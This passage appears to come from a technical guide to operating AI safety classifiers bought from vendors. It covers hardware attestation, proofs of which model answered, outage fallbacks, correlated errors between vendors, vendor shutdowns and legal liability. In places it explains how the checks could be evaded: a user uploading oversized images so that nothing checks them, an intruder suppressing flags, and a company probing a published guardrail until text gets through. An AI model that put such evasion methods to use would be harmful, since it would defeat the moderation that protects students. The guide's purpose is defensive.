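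This works for secret models as well. The tutoring service can't calculate the expected hash of OpenAI's weights, but it could record the hash on the day of its acceptance test. As long as the hash stays the same, the service is using the weights it tested. If the hash changes, the weights have been updated, even if the scores barely move, and the service can repeat the test before students notice anything. The code around the weights has to be open to inspection, because otherwise the program could report one model's hash and load another model.

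The same design also prevents the vendor's staff from reading messages. The operator's server encrypts each message so that only the program in protected memory can read it, and an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets scrambled data. This protection works only if the published code doesn't log messages and the encrypted connection ends inside the protected machine. If a network company decrypts requests on the way, as Cloudflare does for OpenAI's regional addresses, it can read the text before it reaches that machine.

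### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 graphics chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by 15% and increased the wait by 9%.

The wait matters more for a classifier because it reads a whole message and then writes very little. If every check took 16% longer, the tutoring service would need eight machines instead of seven, which would add about $24 a day at the dollar an hour assumed earlier. Machines with suitable chips may cost more per hour.

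The chip can produce one report, which is checked when the program starts, and the program can then sign the verdicts itself. This takes much less processing than producing a new report for every verdict. In another experiment, described below, one report took 98 milliseconds to generate, so two million a day would take 54 hours of processing.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A school that buys the tutoring service might want its own evidence that every reply goes through a safety classifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this. The company running a chatbot puts it inside an enclave, a protected environment like the one above, with an openly published program that passes all the chatbot's inputs and outputs through a guardrail. The chip's report covers the program and the reply, while the company's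 instructions to the chatbot stay private. Users of a demonstration bot on the messaging app Telegram could ask it for the report during a chat.

The researchers tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a byte of the report (100) and the reply itself (100). The check caught every attempt. Running Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds on average inside the enclave, compared with 421 outside it, and a user could verify a report in 5 milliseconds. The machine cost only about $140 a month ($0.192 an hour), though that was 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise have been enough.

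However, the enclave didn't contain Llama Guard 3. The program inside it called the model through the gateway OpenRouter, so the report proved that the program asked OpenRouter for a verdict, but not which model answered. The tutoring service would have the same problem if it put its own code in an enclave and kept calling a vendor. It could prove to a school that it had consulted the vendor's genuine endpoint, but the school would still have to trust the vendor about which model answered.

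### Mathematical proofs and fingerprints

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a vendor show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a result. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights, and then computes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proof, and it doesn't depend on special hardware.

Until recently, proving which model produced an output was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which can guard against both a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who alters the output on its way to the user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for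 MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token. One H100 proves about 111 tokens a second, in blocks of 1,024. By default, each proof covers only the model's top choice for the next token. That is enough for the main verdict of a guard model such as Llama Guard, which starts its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", though it would be a severe limit for a chatbot. The default proof wouldn't cover a score such as 0.42.

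If each of the tutoring service's two million daily checks filled one block, proving them all would require about 214 of these chips running around the clock. At an assumed $2 an hour each, the chips would cost more than $10,000 a day. A smaller classifier and shorter texts would lower the cost, but hardly to that of a free endpoint.

Proving a random sample of verdicts costs far less. The service could keep all its verdicts and pick 2,000 of the day's student messages afterwards, so the vendor couldn't know in advance which verdicts it would have to prove. Proving those 2,000 would take about five hours on one chip and cost about $10. If an intruder were suppressing 450 flags a day, as in the earlier example, daily samples would have a 59% chance of including at least one false verdict on the first day and a 99.8% chance within a week.

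A proof could fail without any tampering. FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while vendors normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies between machines. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Unless the vendor also serves the whole-number version, some untampered verdicts near the boundary between harmful and harmless will fail. If the vendor does serve that version, the operator should run its acceptance test on the whole-number model.

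Sable, Solberg's own system, proves every token of a reply, but it isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, and a vendor that proved every verdict for the tutoring service would reach that number in 14 minutes. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks random samples of the computation the vendor ran, in its normal arithmetic. At the default settings, a vendor could still skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens without failing the check. This is a serious weakness for moderation, because if a general model returns a paragraph of explanation with its verdict, someone could change the risk level from 3 to 0 and leave nearly all the tokens unchanged.

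Fingerprinting schemes need much less computation. *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses some of the model's internal values into a short code while the model runs. In its tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But the checker has to run the same model, so the method works for a hosted copy of Llama Guard and not for a vendor's secret classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids the need for a full copy. The vendor commits to all the internal values, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network, so repeated checks would gradually expose a secret model.

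| Method | Measured cost | Works with secret weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | 3–16% slower for an 8-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 70–95 times the normal cost; proofs of about 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 41–50 times the normal time; 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters; 8 MiB | Yes |
| *TOPLOC* | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checking is faster than running the model | No |
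| Lightweight path proofs | 6 milliseconds to commit; 3.4 MB per proof | Only by revealing some of them |

If the vendor keeps its model secret and the operator makes two million checks a day, hardware attestation is the only one of these methods with low enough overhead to cover every verdict.

### What a valid proof leaves open

**A proof does not show that a verdict is correct.** In the guardrail experiment, Llama Guard 3 had 54% recall on unsafe text from ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. At that rate, the tutoring service would miss 2,300 of its 5,000 harmful messages a day, and every one of those wrong verdicts could come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest company can test text against an openly published guardrail until it finds some that gets through.

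**Someone has to read the code.** A matching measurement shows only that the vendor is running the published program. It will still match if that program contains a rule that passes every message from one customer. A small tutoring company can't audit a vendor's whole system, so it would have to rely on an outside inspector, who would have to look again after each release. A vendor that updates its software every working day would produce about 250 new measurements a year.

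Hardware attestation makes the chip maker a supplier too. Song notes that it depends on the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets. Attestation also ties the service to particular chips, and the designs available for NVIDIA chips don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind in 2025. The vendor and its cloud host have the physical access to the server that these attacks require, while an ordinary hacker on the internet does not. Hardware attestation is therefore more reliable when the threat is a remote intruder or a careless employee than when it is a company determined to cheat. Ansari rated twenty ways of verifying and controlling deployed models, including attestation, and found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

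### Asking for proof, or building it

A vendor that advertises "confidential computing" may mean only that its machines encrypt their memory. The operator can check whether the vendor can prove which model answers by sending a random number and asking for a signed hardware report that includes it. The operator also needs the hash of the weights and either the code behind the report's measurement or the name of an independent inspector. A developer can then automate the check. If the vendor can sign only a declaration of good practice, the operator has no proof of which model answers.

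In that case, the tutoring service can rent a protected machine from a cloud company and run a guard model on it. The service can verify the publisher's signature on the weights when it downloads them, then use the hardware report to check that the machine has loaded the same files. The cloud company's staff can't read the students' messages without a physical attack. But the service then has to maintain and retest the classifier itself, which is the work it wanted to hand to a vendor.

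## Planning for outages, wrong defaults and withdrawal

The checks described so far all need a verdict from the vendor. When none arrives, the operator's code must either let the item through (*fail open*) or block it (*fail closed*). For most messages, the tutoring service would do better to switch to a guard model on its own machines until the vendor recovers. A second vendor also helps during an outage, but on ordinary days it catches fewer extra harmful messages than you would expect from its recall, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. The tutoring service should also have a tested replacement ready, since customers of one moderation company got only 30 minutes' notice that their moderation service was closing.

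### The outage of November 2025

According to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025), customers of the moderation endpoint may have had more errors than usual for 36 hours 20 minutes, from 09:00 UTC on Saturday 1 November 2025 to 21:20 UTC on Sunday. OpenAI classed this as a partial outage and did not publish the share of calls that failed.

Suppose 10% of calls to the classifier failed. The tutoring service's students would send about 1.51 million messages in that time, and about 151,000 would get no verdict, 757 of them harmful. If the service failed open, all 757 would get through, including 681 that the classifier normally catches. If it failed closed, it would block about 150,600 harmless messages. Failing open would let through 68 messages that the classifier normally catches if 1% of calls failed, and about 6,800 if every call failed.

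Failing closed blocks 199 harmless messages for each harmful one it stops. That may be worth it for instructions on making a weapon, but probably not for swearing. The length of the outage matters too. OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) records an incident in April 2025 that lasted about 48 minutes. At the same 10% error rate, failing open during that incident would have let through about 15 messages that the classifier normally catches.

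### Between open and closed

The service has other options for handling the 151,000 messages. The last row assumes a local filter set to a strict threshold, with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate (invented figures).

| What the service does | Harmful messages delivered | Harmless messages affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 757 | None |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 150,600 blocked |
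| Holds messages until the vendor can score them | 76 | 150,600 delayed, of which 1,500 are then blocked |
| Uses a strict local filter | 38 | 7,500 blocked |

The local filter is the best of these for a chat, because a student with homework due on Monday can't wait until Sunday night for a reply. It also makes human review possible, because staff could read the 8,250 messages it flagged in about 69 hours. Reading all the unscored messages would take about 1,260 hours, which means 35 people working around the clock.

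An operator choosing a fallback should check whether it tends to block harmless messages or miss harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and guard models on the same balanced set of about 1,400 texts. Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's general model, flagged 85% of the harmless texts, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. At those rates, Llama would block about 128,000 harmless messages during the outage, which is close to failing closed, while OLMo would let through 410 of the 757 harmful ones. The texts were harder to classify than ordinary homework questions, so both models would probably do better on real traffic. The dedicated guard models flagged fewer harmless texts, but several missed more harm in categories they were not designed to cover.

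Before using any fallback, the service can retry the call. If failures are random, one retry reduces the unscored share from 10% to 1%. But failures in an outage often come in clusters, and thousands of customers retrying at once can slow the recovery. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overwhelmed Cloudflare's dashboard after engineers fixed the original fault. One or two retries, with a random and growing pause before each, are enough.

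The code should also limit how long it waits for an answer, say to two seconds, and then treat the verdict as missing. At 23 calls a second, a vendor that takes 30 seconds to respond leaves nearly 700 calls waiting, and the tutoring service may run out of connections and crash.

Different items need different responses:

| Item without a verdict | Suitable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Student's question to the chatbot | Local filter, then deliver | Most are harmless, and the reply gets its own check |
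| Chatbot's reply | Local filter; if that is down too, a stock "please try again" | The student can ask again, but can't unread dangerous instructions |
| Message to another student | Hold for a few minutes, then use the local filter | A short delay does little harm |
| Photo | Hold until a classifier has checked it | A text filter can't read it |
| Message the local filter flags for self-harm | Deliver it, show a helpline number and alert staff | Blocking could cut off a student who is asking for help |

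If the local filter also fails, the service can reduce its features, for example by turning off photo uploads and messages between students and limiting the chatbot to prewritten hints. Cloudflare's login service, Access, did something similar by accident during the 2025 outage. New logins failed, but people already logged in kept their access. The tutoring service could likewise keep the chat open for students with a long clean record and hold messages from new accounts.

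The service should save any messages it delivers unscored and score them later. If it can make 12 extra calls a second, a backlog of 151,000 messages would take about three and a half hours. Scoring late can't stop anyone from reading a threat, but staff can still act on it. During Cloudflare's outage, its email filter kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, and the company later reviewed the messages it had failed to move automatically.

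**Users can cause missing verdicts on purpose.** OpenAI's endpoint accepts images of up to 20 MB. If the service fails open, meaning it delivers items that get no verdict, a student who learns of this limit can upload a 21 MB picture and know that nothing will check it. The code therefore has to distinguish a fault at the vendor from a request the vendor refuses to process. It should never deliver a refused item unchecked, and can ask the student for a smaller picture. A group of users could also flood the service with messages until it reaches the vendor's call limit, so each account needs its own limit.

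### When a missing verdict looks like a harmless one

In the cases so far, the operator's code could detect that a verdict was missing. A fault is more dangerous when it returns a default value that looks like a real verdict.

Cloudflare gives each visitor to a customer's website a bot score, and a low score means the visitor is probably a program. The scoring software reads a file that normally has about 60 entries. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare was running two versions of its system at the time. The newer one returned errors, while the older one instead gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots also blocked real visitors. Customers on the older version whose rules didn't use the score were not affected.

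On a safety classifier's scale, zero means harmless, so the same fault would make the tutoring service fail open. The main fault at Cloudflare lasted about three hours. In that time, the service would deliver about 570 harmful messages that it normally catches, and it would log no errors.

OpenAI's moderation results can be misread in a similar way. When an operator requests scores along with a chatbot's reply, the field for the scores can contain an error instead. Consider this code:

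```python
if result.get("flagged"):
    block(message)
else:
    deliver(message)
```

An error has no "flagged" entry, so the first line finds nothing. Python treats nothing as false, and the code delivers the message. A safer version has three outcomes:

```python
flagged = result.get("flagged")
if flagged is True:
    block(message)
elif flagged is False:
    deliver(message)
else:
    use_fallback(message)
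```

OpenAI's examples in Python and several other languages stop the program if they find an error. This keeps unchecked content from being delivered, but a live product that did the same would fail closed.

The content filter that Microsoft runs with Azure OpenAI fails open by default. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it and returns the normal success code, 200. The only sign is an error message in a field called "content_filter_result". In January 2024, a developer posted such a response in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The response contained the message "The contents are not filtered", but also a normal finish code and an empty field called "content_filter_results", with an "s". Code that searched that empty field for flagged categories would have found none. The developer asked for help with the blank reply and did not mention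 the missing filter.

**Images can score 0 even when the model is working normally.** Sexual content involving minors is one of seven OpenAI categories that work only on text. The others include hate, harassment and instructions for crimes. If a student photographs a handwritten threat to a classmate and sends only the photo, the score for threatening harassment is 0. Adding the caption "my homework" doesn't help, because the score then applies only to the caption. Each verdict includes a field, "category_applied_input_types", that lists the types of input each score covers. If it doesn't list images for a category, code should record the image as unchecked for that category. The service can also use text-recognition software to extract the writing from the photo and submit it as text, though this won't catch a drawing of a swastika.

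### Noticing the fault

Complete failures are easy to detect with an alarm. The tutoring service normally gets about ten flags a minute on students' messages, so several minutes without one during the day would be very unlikely by chance. A fault that gives a score of zero to only a tenth of requests is harder to detect. The service can send a plainly harmful text every minute and check that the classifier flags it. This has a 90% chance of catching the fault within 22 minutes.

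The vendor's status page is less reliable than these tests. OpenAI notes that its published availability is an aggregate and may differ from an individual customer's. Cloudflare's status page went down during the outage by coincidence, which led some of its engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare also generated a new file every five minutes, and at first some were good and some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. An operator that returned to its vendor after the first successful call would have switched back and forth too, so it is better to wait for, say, ten minutes of normal results.

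The switch to the fallback belongs on the operator's own systems. Most Cloudflare customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the dashboard during the outage, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Some customers bypassed Cloudflare to keep their sites online, but Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) points out that they also lost its protection against attacks. Similarly, a developer who removes the classifier from the code to get the chat working again leaves the chat without its protection, and may forget to put the classifier back.

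### What a second vendor adds

An operator could keep a second vendor in reserve for outages, or send every message to both vendors and block whatever either one flags. Checking every message twice costs more, and it raises recall less when the two classifiers miss the same messages.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together. Applied to missed messages, it is

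both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful messages that each classifier misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated. If both classifiers miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 275 of the tutoring service's 5,000 harmful messages a day. The last column below assumes that each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and that these errors have the same correlation as the misses.

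| Correlation | Harmful messages both miss | Harmless messages flagged by either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 19,800 |
| 0.26 | 167 | 17,200 |
| 0.36 | 212 | 16,300 |
| 0.5 | 275 | 14,900 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 500 | 9,950 |

If the two vendors' errors are unrelated, adding the second catches 450 more harmful messages a day and nearly doubles the wrong flags. A correlation of 0.5 halves both the extra catches, to 225, and the added wrong flags. In every row except the last, each extra harmful message caught comes with about 22 wrong flags, which cost $3.28 in reviewers' time. The service might catch those extra messages more cheaply by lowering the first vendor's threshold. To test this on its labelled set, it can lower the threshold until the first vendor alone raises as many wrong flags as the pair does, then compare recall.

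Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. In judgements taken from the models' internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Mixing families barely reduced how often both models accepted the same false statement, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the rate rose slightly when the judgements were obtained another way. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from different families.

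Mixing families helps more when both classifiers are fairly accurate. When each misses 10% of harmful messages, reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 catches 45 more harmful messages a day. But a second classifier from the same family that missed only 5% would leave 143 messages undetected a day, compared with 167 for one from a different family that missed 10%. An operator should therefore not accept much lower recall for the sake of variety.

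Other studies found strongly related errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), pairs of AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, so an operator that picks the two best classifiers may get two that make many of the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection. One possible explanation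 is that the two models share a base model.

None of these experiments tested moderation services, where results seem more mixed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured agreement between guard models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, the other pairs only 0.47 and 0.48, and each model was more sensitive to certain harms. A 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that all the commercial services had trouble with implicit hate and with texts about LGBTQ+ people, while other faults were specific to a single service. A second vendor may therefore help a lot in one category and hardly at all in another.

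The operator can measure the correlation on its own by running both classifiers on the 865 harmful examples from its acceptance test and counting the texts that both miss. If each misses 86, chance alone would produce about nine shared misses. Thirty shared misses would mean a correlation of about 0.28, and 47 would mean about 0.5.

A second vendor is a useful reserve for outages even if it makes many of the same errors as the first, provided the two don't share a host or a base model service that can fail. A classifier with 90% recall would catch 681 of the 757 unscored harmful messages from the November example, regardless of which ones the first vendor would have missed. But an unused reserve may have an expired key or a call limit that is too low. Sending it 1% of normal traffic would reveal an expired key for about $8 a day at Microsoft's 2024 price, and an occasional test at full load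 would reveal a low call limit. The routine traffic would also send 1% of users' text to another company, even when nothing is wrong.

### When the vendor closes the service

No amount of retrying helps when a vendor withdraws its classifier for good. Customers have had very different amounts of time to prepare:

| Service | Notice | Help with moving |
|---|---|---|
| Smyte | 30 minutes for one customer | Twitter phoned customers to match them with new providers |
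| Perspective API | At least ten months | None |
| Azure Content Moderator | About three years | A named successor |

Smyte was a San Francisco company that detected spam, fraud and abuse for customers such as GoFundMe, Meetup and Zendesk. Twitter bought it in June 2018. A manager at npm, which runs the main registry of JavaScript packages, wrote that Smyte announced the purchase at 6 a.m. and shut off its service 30 minutes later. Developers then could not publish packages or register accounts, so npm had in effect failed closed. 9to5Mac (2018) notes that some customers had multi-year contracts. According to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*, Twitter later admitted it could have given better notice and cited data collection as its reason for the immediate shutdown.

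Perspective API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and checked comments for publishers including the New York Times, will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct migration support. Jigsaw also stopped handling requests for higher call limits in February 2026, which makes it harder for customers to score their archives before the API closes. At ten calls a second, scoring five million comments takes almost six days.

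Many of Perspective's users reached it through other software. Discourse, which makes forum software, has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective, and its staff now recommend switching to another plugin that uses general language models. The old plugin can score a forum's existing posts and save the results, but it doesn't check new posts while this setting is on, so a forum owner who used it to build an archive could leave the forum unmoderated in the meantime.

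Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the old service made a yes-or-no decision for each type of content, while its successor, Azure AI Content Safety, uses different categories with several levels of severity. Even customers who stay with Microsoft therefore have to choose new settings.

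### An exit plan

The operator needs to start saving scores long before it learns of a closure. For each verdict, it should keep all the scores, the date, the model version, the threshold and what the product did. At about 100 bytes a verdict, the tutoring service would store 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. After a closure, nobody can get scores from the old model. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so that researchers can compare later classifiers with Perspective. The operator also needs to keep some of the texts, because it can't tell from scores alone how a new classifier would have judged them.

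The labelled set from the acceptance test is the most useful thing to keep. Labelling its 38,650 messages took 322 hours, or four weeks for two people. With the set, the service can test a replacement in a day. It should run this test every year on at least one vendor and one guard model, and maintain working code for whichever does best. If a vendor withdraws with half an hour's warning, as Smyte did, the guard model may be the only option, because signing up with a new vendor can take longer.

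No replacement will match the old service exactly. Hartmann and colleagues looked for a successor to Perspective with both citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures, and found none. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. Some guard models use a prompt to define harm, and the researchers also object that people rarely track changes to these prompts. An operator can easily track them by storing the prompt with its code.

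If there is time, both classifiers should run in parallel for a few weeks, with only the old one acting on messages. Staff then need to read only samples of the messages on which the two disagree, since those that both flag or both pass don't affect the comparison. Suppose that on a typical day, the old classifier alone flags 5,000 messages and the new one alone flags 7,000. Staff read 300 from each group and find 45 harmful ones in the first and 30 in the second. (These figures are invented.)

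| | Flagged only by the old | Flagged only by the new |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmful in the sample of 300 | 45 (15%) | 30 (10%) |
| Estimated harmful a day | 750 | 700 |
| Estimated harmless a day | 4,250 | 6,300 |

The difference of 50 harmful messages is well within sampling error, so the two classifiers have similar recall. But the new one wrongly flags about 2,050 more messages a day, which would cost $308 in reviewers' time. Reading the 600 messages takes five hours.

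The new classifier needs its own thresholds. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and found that they judged the same content differently. The Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study reports that Mistral's service was the most likely to classify texts as hate speech, while Perspective was among the most measured. A forum that moved from Perspective to Mistral and kept its threshold of 0.7 could block far more posts.

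The service should use its labelled set to choose the new classifier's threshold for each category, as it did for the first vendor. Choosing the threshold at which the new classifier flags as many messages as the old one did would keep the reviewers' workload the same, but the flagged messages may be different ones, with more swearing and fewer threats. Some services, including Azure's and Amazon Bedrock's according to *Poly-Guard* (2025), don't provide explicit scores, so their customers can only choose among a few fixed levels.

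The service can then switch 5% of its students, watch the flags and complaints for several days, and move the rest in stages. It should finish well before the closing date, while it can still go back.

Developers need to rehearse these plans. On a test server, they can block the vendor's address for an hour, then return errors in place of scores, and finally return zero for every message. Each time, a harmful test message should go to the fallback and an alarm should reach whoever is on call. Careless code is most likely to fail the test that returns zeros.

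## Assigning responsibility by law, contract and records

At 04:00 one Monday, an hour after the tutoring service's nightly test, the vendor replaces its model without telling anyone, and recall falls from 90% to 86%. At 21:14 the chatbot tells a 14-year-old how to hurt herself. The new model gives that reply a self-harm score of 0.31. The service's threshold is 0.4, so the reply goes through, and the girl follows it and ends up in hospital. The next test reveals the change about six hours later. (The event is invented.)

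Four companies contributed to that verdict: the tutoring company, a hosted gateway, the vendor, and the supplier of the general-purpose model that the vendor adapted. The girl's parents will probably claim against the tutoring company first, because it is the only one they know. None of the EU laws described below clearly required the vendor to announce the update to a service like this one, and vendors' standard terms usually let a customer recover little. The tutoring company therefore needs a contract that requires notice of model updates, and records that show when the model changed.

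### What European law required

The EU's AI Act deals directly with suppliers, but mainly for high-risk systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text in force since 27 July 2026. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for that system to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The article doesn't mention notice of updates, though the supplier's help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act.

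Many chat products are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Education is one of the high-risk areas, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but the Act lists particular uses within it, such as deciding admissions and evaluating what students have learned. A chatbot that only explains fractions is probably not covered, but one whose marks schools use to decide what a student learns next probably is. The duties for high-risk uses do not start until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

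A customer can also turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If a school starts grading with a chatbot sold for homework help, the school takes on the provider's legal role, and the tutoring company that sold the chatbot has to give the school documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

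Article 25 gives suppliers such as the vendor no similar way to avoid the written agreement. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks it should, except where a supplier knew of and accepted the high-risk use, for example by marketing its product for it. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes the paper.) Schnurr also proposes that each supplier deal only with its direct customer, so the base-model supplier would inform the vendor, which would inform the tutoring company. This is practical because the tutoring company may not know who made the base model, but a warning would have to pass through an extra company before reaching anyone who could lower a threshold.

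The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, suppliers have had to document each new model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The vendor in this case should have that documentation, and the tutoring company can ask to see it.

**The GDPR covers the girl's messages at any level of risk.** Under this EU data protection law, the tutoring company is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor and the gateway are *processors*, which act on the controller's instructions. Article 28 requires a contract in which the processor promises to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor needs the controller's permission to use a subprocessor, and is liable to the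 controller for that subprocessor's failures. After a data breach, the processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", and the controller then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

These rules didn't require the vendor to announce a new model, because a less accurate model can still handle the girl's data lawfully. But if an intruder changed her self-harm score, that would be a breach under the GDPR, which covers the unlawful alteration of personal data. A self-harm score attached to a student's account is personal data.

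The Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, applies to services that carry or store what their users post. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot's reply to one student, but it would cover a forum where students answer each other's questions. The forum's operator must tell users why it removed a post and whether software made the decision. Unless it is a small company, it must also publish a yearly report with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. These duties fall on the operator, not the vendor, so an operator that still reported the 90% recall from its acceptance test once Monday's update was in place would be publishing a wrong figure.

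Financial firms have the strictest rules on outside technology vendors. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for work it hands to a vendor. Its contracts must cover where the vendor processes data, the level of service, help during incidents, and termination. If the service supports a critical function, the vendor must also accept audits, report developments that could materially affect the service, and provide a transition period on exit. A bank has to report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, so it needs to hear from its vendor within hours too. DORA doesn't apply to the tutoring company, but its list of terms is a good starting point for any vendor contract.

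### Who pays the family

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving carelessness. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it treats software as a product even if customers use it only over the internet. The makers of the product and of a defective component can both be liable, and Agent Liability EU points out that an injured person can recover from any party that contributed to the damage. A contract between the companies can't take that right away.

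The directive also covers defects that arise from a later update under the maker's control, which fits Monday's event well. Courts have not yet decided whether a harmful chatbot reply is a defect in the software or only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. They also haven't decided whether a rented classifier counts as a component of the chatbot.

| Company | What it owed on that Monday | What a high-risk product would add from December 2027 |
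|---|---|---|
| Tutoring company | Choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees; protect the data; answer for a defective product | Manage risks, keep logs, and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Gateway | Follow instructions; report data breaches | A written agreement on information and help, unless it only publishes open-source software |
| Vendor | The same as the gateway; possibly answer for a defective component | A written agreement, which could include notice of updates |
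| Base-model supplier | Document the model for the vendor; no GDPR duties if the vendor runs its own copy | The same agreement with the tutoring company, or only with the vendor if Schnurr's reading prevails |

### American cases against AI vendors

In the United States, a major test of an AI vendor's liability concerns hiring. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday, which helps employers screen applicants, and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* explains that federal employment law covers "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that its software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and did more than mechanically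 apply the employers' criteria.

An agent normally works under someone's control. Employers can't inspect Workday's rules, but Chang argues that they still have control because they can end the contract, turn features off, audit the results and override individual decisions. Chang would therefore hold a vendor liable if its scores carry weight in a decision, but not if it only supplies a database. The vendor of a safety classifier looks more like the first kind. However, the argument depends on the word "agent" in employment law, so the girl's parents couldn't simply use it.

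Workday says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. A moderation vendor could make the same defence. OpenAI's advice that customers treat its scores as signals for their own policies would support it.

No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of the company's latest attempt to have the claims dismissed (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked her to stop the applicants, including more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, from suing as a group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

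A Florida case bears on the liability of base-model suppliers. A mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. She alleged that Google contributed technology and took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. In May 2025 the court held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. At that stage the court had to assume that her allegations were true. By the same reasoning, a company that helped the vendor adapt its base model would be more exposed than one that only published the weights.

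### Should the operator answer for everything?

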